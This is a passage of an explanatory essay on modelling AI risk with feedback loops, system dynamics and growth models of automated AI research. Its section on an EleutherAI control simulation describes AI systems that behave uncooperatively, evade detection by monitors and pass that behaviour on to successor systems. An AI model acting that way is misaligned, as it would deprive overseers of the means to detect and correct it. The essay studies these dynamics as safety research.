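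A fault tree for this case could have the top event "reviewers accept insecure code as normal", but no failure event to start from. Every month, the agent follows the surrounding code, the tests run correctly and the reviewers apply their usual standard. The share of new code without the check never rises by more than half a percentage point in a month, so no month stands out as the one in which a failure occurred.

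A defender of fault trees could include the basic event "company has no fixed standard", which would point to the right remedy. But that condition is true from the first day, when the codebase is still fairly safe. To show when the codebase becomes unsafe, the analyst would have to unroll the loop month by month, choose a threshold, and calculate separately when the code crosses it.

Whether the loop makes the problem grow or shrink depends on how the agent responds to existing code. If the agent left out the check only 0.8 times as often as the code it read, the problem would gradually disappear. Carlucci and colleagues do not estimate this ratio, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes an experiment that could help estimate it. The researchers created versions of software projects that differed only in whether related code was secure, then compared the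 security of the code that agents added. This measures the codebase's effect on the agent, but the strength of the whole loop also depends on how much insecure code reviewers let through.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites a GitHub figure that more than 1.1 million public software projects adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025, and argues that people are unlikely to review all the resulting code thoroughly. Developers also mix AI-written code with their own, often without labelling it, which would make the loop hard to measure in a real codebase.

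### Unwilling operators and missing feedback

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list reasons why people might lose control of a system that contains AI, and sort them by the part of the control loop they affect. One reason is dependence. Operators who can shut a system down in time may know that they should, but refuse because their company needs the revenue, a public service relies on the system, or they have staked their reputations on it.

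Other reasons are speed and complacency. If an AI acts faster than its operators can react, they have to predict what it will do, which is difficult with a complex system. If several years pass without an accident, a company or government may relax its safeguards, although it may just have been lucky.

Operators' dependence on AI connects its growth to the control structure. The more a system earns, the more its operators would lose by shutting it down, so they become less willing to do it and the system goes on earning. Barrett and colleagues do not draw this loop. Their main table works back from a hazard to the characteristics of AI that could cause it, as a fault tree does. They acknowledge that a path in their diagram may be only the last part of a longer one, because a control system is a loop.

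They tested their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats, and many of the general causes applied. The test shows the list can prompt ideas, but not that it is complete, which they do not claim.

Feedback can also be missing between the teams that build a system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems much less general than a coding agent: a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Unlike Carlucci and colleagues, they could question people who worked on such systems.

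In all three cases they found missing feedback between teams. Developers often trained a model on data that another team had collected earlier, with no feedback between the two. For the image generators, a specialist in responsible AI gave safety requirements to a product manager, who passed them on to data scientists. The specialist received no feedback from the data scientists, so could not tell whether the data met the requirements.

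The control structure can change without any change to the software. Doctors who are allowed to ignore the sepsis warning control the diagnosis, but if their hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining or wider use can give a system new capabilities before anyone updates its safeguards. They say that conventional STPA rarely considers this because engineers developed it for systems with fixed capabilities.

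*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes it as an open question whether Leveson's approach works as well for AI as for aircraft or chemical plants. One difficulty is that developers often specify an AI system through examples instead of written procedures. Investigators of the reactor accident in England could compare the software with its written instructions and see that it had followed them. A coding agent has no complete set of instructions, so investigators could not determine in the same way whether it had worked as intended.

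### Beyond one company

Carlucci and colleagues draw their system boundary around a single developer. They treat harm to the public as a loss for society, which would need its own analysis at a higher level. Their analysis also excludes competitors and any pressure they create to relax safeguards. Barrett and colleagues mention competition as a reason for weakening safeguards, but they do not analyse regulators or the interactions between separate AI systems.

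*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how analysts use STPA to map both the process in which people use an algorithm and the wider institutions that are supposed to keep it safe. In a 2026 LessWrong essay named after Leveson's book, a former member of the UK government's AI Security Institute sketches a hierarchy that runs from an AI agent through its developer's research and deployment teams and the company's leaders to regulators, courts and insurers.

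The essay adds that AI could influence every level above it. For instance, companies could use AI to lobby regulators, which might weaken the rules on AI. Automating research would leave fewer people inside a company who might notice and report a problem. These effects could form reinforcing loops in which weaker oversight leads to still weaker oversight. AI might also help regulators keep up with new technology, which would strengthen oversight. The author calls the diagram "ridiculously simplified", and it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

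### The missing growth loop

None of these analyses models the feedback loop between AI capability and resources. In the FRAM model, compute is a background condition that stays constant throughout a coding task. Revenue appears in the STPA analysis only as something the company could lose. The diagram shows no cause for the arrival of a new model. Barrett and colleagues list self-improving AI among the cases they have not yet addressed.

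This is reasonable for a study of how a company supervises one coding task, but it becomes a problem over several years because growth affects the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers come under more strain as agents produce more code. Suppose one company's amount of code doubles every year while its number of reviewers rises by 20%. The review time available for each change falls to 60% of its original level after one year and 22% after three. If a second company adds reviewers at the same rate but its amount of code grows by only 30% a year, 79% of the review time remains after three years. The first company would need to change its review process much sooner than the second.

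## The case for simulating stocks and flows

The two companies with growing amounts of code have the same control structure and differ only in how fast things change. Supporters of system dynamics argue that such rates belong in the model. A loop's behavior depends on its gain, its delay and whatever eventually limits it, so to predict where it will lead, an analyst has to include all three and calculate the result.

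Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, set out the method in a 1961 book, and John Sterman's 2000 textbook is now a common reference. Leveson's group uses the method alongside STAMP to simulate how controls weaken over time.

### Diagrams of loops, stocks and flows

The analyst often starts with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join variables that affect one another. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, a rise in the first variable raises the second, and a minus sign means that a rise in the first lowers the second. For example, the arrow from capability to revenue has a plus sign, and the arrow from the price of chips to the number a company buys has a minus sign.

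A causal loop diagram can contain loops, which a fault tree cannot, but it does not show their gain. The two bank runs would therefore have the same diagram. To tell them apart, the analyst has to work out which variables are stocks.

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath or the chips a company owns. Flows fill and drain it, and nothing else can change it:

Stock now = stock at the start + everything that has flowed in − everything that has flowed out

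Stocks preserve a system's history, which the Boolean equations for the AI loop left out. Diagrams show stocks as rectangles and flows as pipes with valves.

A computer then simulates the system in short steps of, say, a tenth of a year. At each step, it calculates every flow from the current size of the stocks, adds or subtracts the resulting amounts, and repeats with the new stocks. Each step uses only the results of the previous one, so no quantity has to be known before the computer has calculated it. In effect, the simulation unrolls the loop into very short cycles, using numbers instead of true and false.

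### The AI loop as two stocks

Let C be a company's capability and R its resources, each measured on a scale that starts at 1. A simple model of the loop is:

dC/dt = aR − dC

dR/dt = bC − eR

The left-hand sides are the rates at which capability and resources change. Resources create capability at rate a, and capability brings in resources at rate b. Capability loses value at rate d, as systems become obsolete, and resources run down at rate e, as chips wear out and the company spends money.

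The loop grows only if ab > de. To see why, suppose capability stays at 1 long enough for resources R to settle at b/e, where the inflow b equals the outflow eR. These resources create new capability at a rate of ab/e, while existing capability decays at rate d. Capability can rise only if ab/e > d, which is the familiar condition that the loop gain, ab/(de), must be above one.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.3 per year and that d and e are both 0.2. The gain is 0.09/0.04, or 2.25. When d and e are equal, the long-run growth rate is the square root of ab, minus d, so capability and resources both grow at 10% a year. If a falls to 0.1, perhaps because further progress requires more resources, the gain drops to 0.75 and both stocks eventually shrink by about 2.7% a year.

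The model also includes delay. Halving all four rates leaves the gain at 2.25 but slows growth to 5% a year, so capability takes about 14 years to double instead of seven.

The model can also be used to work out what happens when the money stops. Suppose customers and investors abandon the company, so that b falls to zero while a, d and e keep their original values. Resources begin to shrink at once, but capability rises for another 20 months because the company still has its chips and cash. Capability then stays above its starting level until almost four years after the funding stops. A regulator who cut off a company's funding would therefore not see its capability fall right away.

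### Adding a limit

Nothing grows at 10% a year forever. Suppose that resources become harder to obtain as the company acquires more of them, because it has already bought most of the available chips and electricity. The analyst can represent this by multiplying the inflow of resources by (1 − R/K), where K is the level at which no more are available:

dR/dt = bC(1 − R/K) − eR

With K set at 18 and the original rates, growth looks much the same as before at first, then slows:

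| Years from now | Capability without a limit | Capability with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 55 | 11.6 |
| Eventually | Grows without end | 15 |

The right-hand column follows an S-shaped curve. Capability rises fastest between years 20 and 30 and then levels off, because scarcity has by then reduced the gain almost to one. Doubling K would double the final level but make little difference in the first ten years, so early growth is poor evidence of where the limit is.

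Regulation could also stop the growth if it tightened quickly enough. Suppose that there are no restraints at the start, and that each year capability grows by 10% of whatever part of it regulators have not yet restrained, while regulators extend their restraints by some percentage of the same part. If that percentage is 5%, the unrestrained part still grows, and capability grows at an increasing pace. At 10%, capability rises by the same amount every year. At 15%, it levels off at three times its starting level. Wherever capability starts, it levels off only if the regulators' percentage is higher than capability's 10%. A delay between a problem and the rule that addresses it would make the regulators' task harder.

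### A tipping point in the workload

Researchers have applied system dynamics to accidents many times. *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, by Shire, Jun and Robinson, reviews forty studies of safety problems. One of the clearest models concerns organisations that collapse under a series of minor problems, each of which they know how to solve.

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) begins with the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes. One crew had to deal with narrow runways, drifting cloud, garbled radio messages and a legal limit on their working hours. None of these problems was very unusual, but under their combined pressure the captain began to take off without clearance.

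The model has one main stock, the interruptions that people have not yet resolved. New interruptions flow in, and people reduce the stock by resolving them. If they make a mistake on an interruption, it stays in the stock. Stress is the pace at which people would have to work to clear the stock in time, divided by their normal pace. A little stress makes them work faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to error.

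This hump-shaped relationship between stress and work speed creates two loops. Below the peak, a larger backlog increases stress, which speeds up the work and reduces the backlog, so the loop is balancing. Beyond the peak, the added stress slows the work and the backlog grows further, so the loop is reinforcing. The effect of stress on work speed therefore changes sign as the system runs, which no single fault tree or causal loop diagram would show.

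Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by increasing the rate of interruptions for one minute. When the rate rose by 100%, the backlog grew, people worked faster, and everything returned to normal. With a rise of 120%, performance collapsed and the backlog never returned to normal. About seven minutes into that run, long after the extra interruptions had stopped, people were resolving interruptions more slowly than new ones arrived.

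The model behaves this way because it has two fixed points. One is stable, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The other is an unstable tipping point: a backlog slightly below it shrinks, and one slightly above it grows. As the normal workload rises, the two points move closer together, until at full capacity the smallest disturbance is enough to make the backlog keep growing.

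Random variation in the arrival of interruptions can also push the system past the tipping point. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation, and the average time before collapse fell steeply as variation increased. Even at the lowest level, the system took anywhere from 78 to 15,000 minutes to collapse.

In a crisis, stepping back to rethink a problem helps when the problem is new, but it takes time, and close to the tipping point the delay can itself cause the collapse. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend that people in such situations follow rules set in advance, such as the hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back whether or not they have reached the summit.

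The hump-shaped curve comes from a much-criticised line of research that began with electric shocks to mice. The researchers defend using it for urgent tasks, where the evidence is better. But their main result doesn't require the full curve. A tipping point exists whenever unresolved problems accumulate and a large enough backlog makes people less effective. Reviewers of AI-written code could reach one if a growing queue made them rush and the errors they missed came back as more work.

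### The Westray mine

In May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, Canada, killing 26 miners. A power company had contracted to pay for all the coal the mine produced, up to an agreed amount, with no payment for any shortfall. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2002) models the mine as four connected parts: production, staff, safety and mine capacity.

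In the central loop, roof falls and other incidents reduce the mine's capacity, so unfilled orders pile up. Managers push harder for production and pay less attention to safety. Conditions become more dangerous and miners take more risks, which leads to more incidents. Experienced miners leave, and managers replace them with less-trained workers. Balancing loops work against this, because both managers and miners become more careful when incidents rise.

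Cooke ran the model under different conditions:

| Run | Normal incidents per week | Capacity lost per incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 0 | None | Production stays steady |
| Normal losses | 1 | 1% | Backlog returns to normal within two years, but the incident rate fluctuates for longer |
| High losses | 4 | 5% | Capacity falls by two thirds within a year and incidents accelerate |
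| High losses, safety first | 4 | 5% | Incidents stay under control, although capacity takes about 30 years to recover |

The last two runs differ in only one number, which sets how strongly production pressure reduces the managers' commitment to safety. With that link almost removed, the mine still fails commercially but does not become steadily more dangerous. In the run that ends in disaster, managers keep hiring to make up for lost production, so the number of people in the mine rises as the mine becomes less safe.

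The "normal losses" run shows why a good safety record can mislead. Managers respond to a rise in incidents with more training and attention, but the incident rate reaches its lowest point up to 50 weeks after their commitment has peaked. Someone who judged them by that year's incidents would praise them while their commitment was declining.

These results illustrate how the disaster could have developed, but they do not establish that it happened that way. Nobody had measured how production pressure affected the managers' commitment, so Cooke chose a plausible mathematical form for the relationship. He notes that the model leaves out geology, and that the coal seam may have been too unstable for any managers to operate safely. The model also leaves out the explosion itself, and Cooke treats a rapidly rising incident rate as a sign that one would eventually occur.

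### Simulations of safety at NASA

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Leveson's group drew the feedback loops that they thought had weakened safety at NASA. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a reinforcing loop in which each success in meeting the launch schedule raised expectations and added to the pressure. In another loop, fixing problems made people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. An accident usually didn't follow for years, which seemed to confirm that the reduced effort was harmless.

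When the group simulated a simple version of these loops, risk rose and fell in long waves, building up unnoticed while the programme appeared to be doing well. The group concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seems most successful.

They then built a larger model with nine parts, using interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience with NASA. In one set of runs, they varied how much work NASA gave to outside contractors. As contracting increased, risk hardly changed until NASA no longer had enough expertise to supervise the contractors, and then it rose steeply. An analyst who had data only from before that point would have concluded that contracting was safe.

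Dulac and colleagues also used the model to rank hazards. A STAMP analysis of a proposed safety authority at NASA had listed 250 risks, far too many to monitor, and simulation helped them pick the ones most likely to give early warning of danger. This partly answers the complaint that STPA offers no grounds for addressing one hazard before another, since they ranked the risks by simulated effect and did not need a probability for the accident.

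In a later study, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) interviewed 44 NASA employees and simulated the development of the spacecraft for Constellation, NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon. In the simulation, aggressively enforcing the schedule changed the completion time by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, but it made the finished system much less safe. Giving safety a higher priority early on reduced costs, since engineers found problems before they became expensive to correct.

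Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that this result surprised managers more than safety engineers. It came from a model, not a comparison of real projects. The employees helped to develop and validate the model, so it may partly reproduce what they already believed about deadlines. The model made it possible to check whether those beliefs were consistent with one another and to calculate how large the effects would be if they were true.

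### A model of keeping AI under control

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a simulation of whether people will keep control of advanced AI as AI systems take over the work of building their successors. David Johnston, its main author, divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Behaviour is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in later systems. If an AI is uncooperative in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour counts as uncooperative.

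The main stocks are the two kinds of AI labour, the problems that developers have found and fixed, the problems they have found but not yet fixed, and the ways in which misbehaviour can escape detection. They form several loops:

- **Reproduction.** Uncooperative systems help to build successors that are also uncooperative, and cooperative systems do the same for cooperation.
- **Evasion.** Uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection, so developers fix fewer problems and the uncooperative share grows.
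- **Correction.** Cooperative systems and people find misbehaviour and fix it, which reduces the uncooperative share.

Cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative ones by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. Nothing leaks the other way.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, so fast and slow expansions of AI follow the same curve at different speeds. Johnston therefore does not have to forecast the growth loop, which other researchers have modelled separately. In this model, slowing AI down would help only if the work of finding and fixing problems did not slow down too. For example, if AI labour doubled every ten months instead of every five and fixes took as long as they do now, developers would fix twice as many known problems per doubling.

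The starting values come from a mixture of data and judgement:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of about 2.5%, and an estimate that monitoring covers half |
| Time for a known kind of misbehaviour to halve | 4 months | Audit scores in five reports on Anthropic's models |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Growth in revenue and computing power |
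| Leakage | 6.2% | Calculated so that the model matches today's misbehaviour |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour compared with cooperative | 1 to 1 | Judgement |

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. At that level, about 25 of every 100 units of new AI labour come from uncooperative systems reproducing themselves, and leakage adds almost five more. Fixes intercept roughly a fifth of these 30, leaving 24. Some of the intercepted work is discarded instead of corrected, which reduces the total to about 96. The uncooperative share of new labour is therefore 24 out of 96, or 25%, so the overall share stops rising.

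Johnston treats any share above 10% as high risk. In the central run, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, if AI keeps growing at its present rate. There is no moment at which people hand over control, and nothing special happens when the two kinds of labour are equal.

Any one of several changes would keep the share below 10%. Leakage could be half the estimate, or uncooperative systems could be about 30% worse at reproducing themselves. Developers could also triple their investment in monitoring or fix known problems six times as fast. Nobody can fix a problem they have not found, so even an extremely high rate of fixing would only bring the share down to about 8%. Changing today's uncooperative share makes no difference in the long run, since the share in the central model returns to the same level.

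To allow for uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run in 35% of the simulated futures. The group then tested whether people could tell early which kind of future they were in. Of the futures in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. But for every future that ended well, there was a bad one with observed misbehaviour that stayed within two percentage points of the good one's, so a clean record could never prove that AI was under control.

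The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI systems, and scores in Anthropic's reports tend to rise in this way. This is a weak test, because almost any account in which audits improve would predict the same.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself. Johnston says this is untrue at present but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also omits factors that could make the outcome worse, such as leakage that rises as AI pursues more ambitious goals. It assumes that policy never changes. It becomes unreliable when the uncooperative share is large, because it does not include uncooperative systems attacking cooperative ones or companies moving resources into safety.

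### Do the curves just reflect the chosen numbers?

A critic can object that a modeller's assumptions determine the results. Cooke and Rohleder (2005), in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk*, acknowledge that the same simulated production system can run safely or end in disaster, depending on the parameters. No one knows the true strength of production pressure at the Westray mine, and reducing it to 0.3 in the model of the mine is enough to stop incidents from growing exponentially, although they then swing between 15 and 50 a week.

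A defender can partly answer this with the two-stock AI model, because some of its results do not depend on the values of the four rates. The loop grows if ab is greater than de. Because a and b affect the growth rate only through their product, halving either one slows growth by the same amount. We can therefore tell without measuring a or b that weakening b matters, contrary to the Boolean analysis that started from "C false".

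Other results hold for most plausible values but not all. Suppose an analyst thinks a and b are each between 0.2 and 0.4, and d and e are each between 0.1 and 0.3. The gain could then be anything from 0.44 to 16, but if the four rates are independent and all values in those ranges are equally likely, the loop grows in about 96% of cases.

That percentage still depends on the ranges. If a and b were also between 0.1 and 0.3, the loop would grow in only half of the cases. EleutherAI's figure of 35% would also change if Johnston had sampled leakage from a different range. It describes the futures he considered possible, not a measured chance of success.

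The accident models give both kinds of result. The workload model has a tipping point because of its structure, but the exact position of that point, between a rise of 100% and one of 120%, depends on the numbers. EleutherAI's finding that fixing problems faster cannot make up for failing to detect them also comes from structure, since it follows from how the model connects detection and repair. The estimate that monitoring needs to triple depends on the central values.

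Varying the numbers cannot reveal a loop that the modeller has left out. For example, without the limit on resources, no choice of a, b, d and e makes capability speed up and then level off in an S-shaped curve.

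## How strong the loop between AI and AI research is

If the loop between AI and AI research is weak, an analyst can keep the fault tree and add one event, such as "AI speeds up AI research somewhat". If the loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself, the tree leaves out the main mechanism even with that event added.

A diagram of the loop can't show which case applies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws it as better AI leading to more productive research, which leads to better AI, but adds that "the existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself". AI may speed up tasks that were not holding research back, and the extra research may not produce better systems. Most researchers take their growth law from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

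### The software growth model

The model is usually applied to software, which here means everything that improves an AI system without extra chips, such as better algorithms, training methods and data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the model with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need 3 months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows because each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling instead required 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three would take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress would speed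 up.

In the general version, let A be software efficiency and E the research effort that goes into improving it:

Growth rate of A = constant × E^x × A^(−y)

The exponent x is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^x, and x is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent y measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each time A doubles, growth from the same effort slows by a factor of 2^y.

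Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The equation then becomes:

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(x − y)

The growth rate rises if x is greater than y, or equivalently if r = x/y is greater than one. If r is exactly one, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below one, the growth rate falls. The threshold in the two-stock model instead determined whether capability grew at all.

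Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show that each doubling takes 2^(y − x) times as long as the one before. If x is 1, this factor is 0.89 for an r of 1.2 and 1.19 for an r of 0.8. Suppose that the first doubling takes 30 days:

| Doubling | Days at r = 0.8 | Days at r = 1 | Days at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 36 | 30 | 27 |
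| 3rd | 42 | 30 | 24 |
| 5th | 60 | 30 | 19 |
| 10th | 143 | 30 | 11 |
| First ten together | 738 | 300 | 188 |

At an r of 1.2, all later doublings would fit into the first 275 days, and efficiency would become infinite. No real system can do that, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling on software efficiency. They guess that this ceiling is between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI systems able to do all AI research.

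The left-hand column is also alarming, because even a fading loop produces ten doublings in two years, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. An analyst who entered "r is greater than one" in a fault tree as the dangerous event would miss this case. Eth and Davidson calculate that even at an r of 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly equal to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems when they wrote, which came from hardware and spending as well as software.

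### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by looking at periods when people did it. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli (2026) uses this method in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He pools four sources and estimates that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of staff, so r is 1.07.

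Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, whose best data were on image recognition. Epoch measured effort in that field by counting the people who published relevant papers, and estimated r at 1.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for two kinds of progress that these figures mostly leave out: improvements made after a model's main training and entirely new capabilities. They thought each might double r, and settled on a best guess of 1 to 4.

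Davidson and Houlden later adjusted further for shortages of compute and arrived at a median of 1.2. Tadepalli compares these figures with others, including two by Ho and Whitfill, who also wrote for Epoch.

| Source | Main evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
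| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted upward | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values both above and below one. Computing power grew throughout the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments.

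Tadepalli also objects that the basic model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. This implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

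Tadepalli measures capability with the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting figure for capability, comparable to r, is 3.45, so efficiency is probably the bottleneck.

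Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of the draws, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerated in none of the draws where that speed was in its slowest fifth, but in 85% of those where it was in its fastest fifth.

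An analyst could put Tadepalli's two conditions under an AND gate in a fault tree. Multiplying 56% by 85% gives 48%, almost the same as the simulation's result. But the gate adds little to this estimate, since both percentages come from the growth model.

### Does scarce compute cap the loop?

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

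How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. When the elasticity is above one, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies labour while compute stays fixed:

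| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

In the first two rows, research effort reaches a limit. After that, gains in efficiency no longer add to effort, so the loop weakens over time, however high r was at the start.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got two conflicting answers. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on existing chips. In their second model, researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the leading AI systems, which keep getting bigger, and the elasticity is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and they suggest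 randomised trials to test which model is more accurate.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect a way around the compute shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers with plenty of time could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Some improvements, such as better ways of prompting a finished model, hardly need large experiments.

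These replies work best if lessons from small systems carry over to large ones, and there is evidence that some do not. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for large systems than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to exploit it, so AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms while AI systems stopped improving.

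Neither side has the data to settle this. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, which means labour can replace compute without limit, though with diminishing returns. Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so his 49% figure applies only if neither kind of compute is a bottleneck.

Training a new system can take months, which also limits how fast the loop can run, because each cycle takes at least as long as its slowest step. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. They still found that AI progress could easily average more than three times today's pace over a year. In their main model, they put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

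### The loops through chips, revenue and investment

All these estimates hold the number of chips fixed. In reality, better AI also brings in money for more chips, as in the AI loop described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues combine the software loop with these economic loops and find that AI progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than one:

- **Software.** Better AI improves algorithms, which improve AI.
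- **Training.** Better AI brings in money for more training compute and data, which improve AI directly.
- **Research compute.** Better AI brings in money for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve algorithms.

The channels' strengths add up, so a software loop that would fade by itself can still contribute to acceleration. For example, if three channels had strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, each would be well below the threshold of one, but their total would be 1.1. An analyst who gave each loop its own box in a fault tree, joined by an OR gate, would conclude that none of them was strong enough.

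The economic loops are slower because data centres take years to build. Tadepalli therefore leaves the growth of compute out of his model, and Cunningham and colleagues focus on the software loop in their data analysis.

A slow loop can still be powerful. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for the hardware equivalent of r, meaning that between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative research spending was followed by about five doublings in the computing power per dollar of AI chips. They think this estimate is probably too high, since some of the gain came from larger factories and more experienced workers.

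Investors can also fund the loop before any customer pays. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors provide most of what the companies spend. The investment loop therefore depends on what people expect AI to earn, and it could weaken much faster if investors became less optimistic than if sales fell. Local opposition also slows the loop. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

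Governments have more ways to act on the economic loops than on the software loop. They can count chips, tax them or restrict their export. Eth and Davidson point out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on measuring compute, and that rapid software progress would make those measurements a poor guide to what an AI system can do. Regulators would also need to monitor research inside AI companies.

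The software loop could accelerate without affecting most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other. Progress would be very fast for a while, but the total cost would never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

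### Measurements of AI's effect on research

The estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all AI research. To judge the loop today, researchers need to know how much each improvement in AI raises research output while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.

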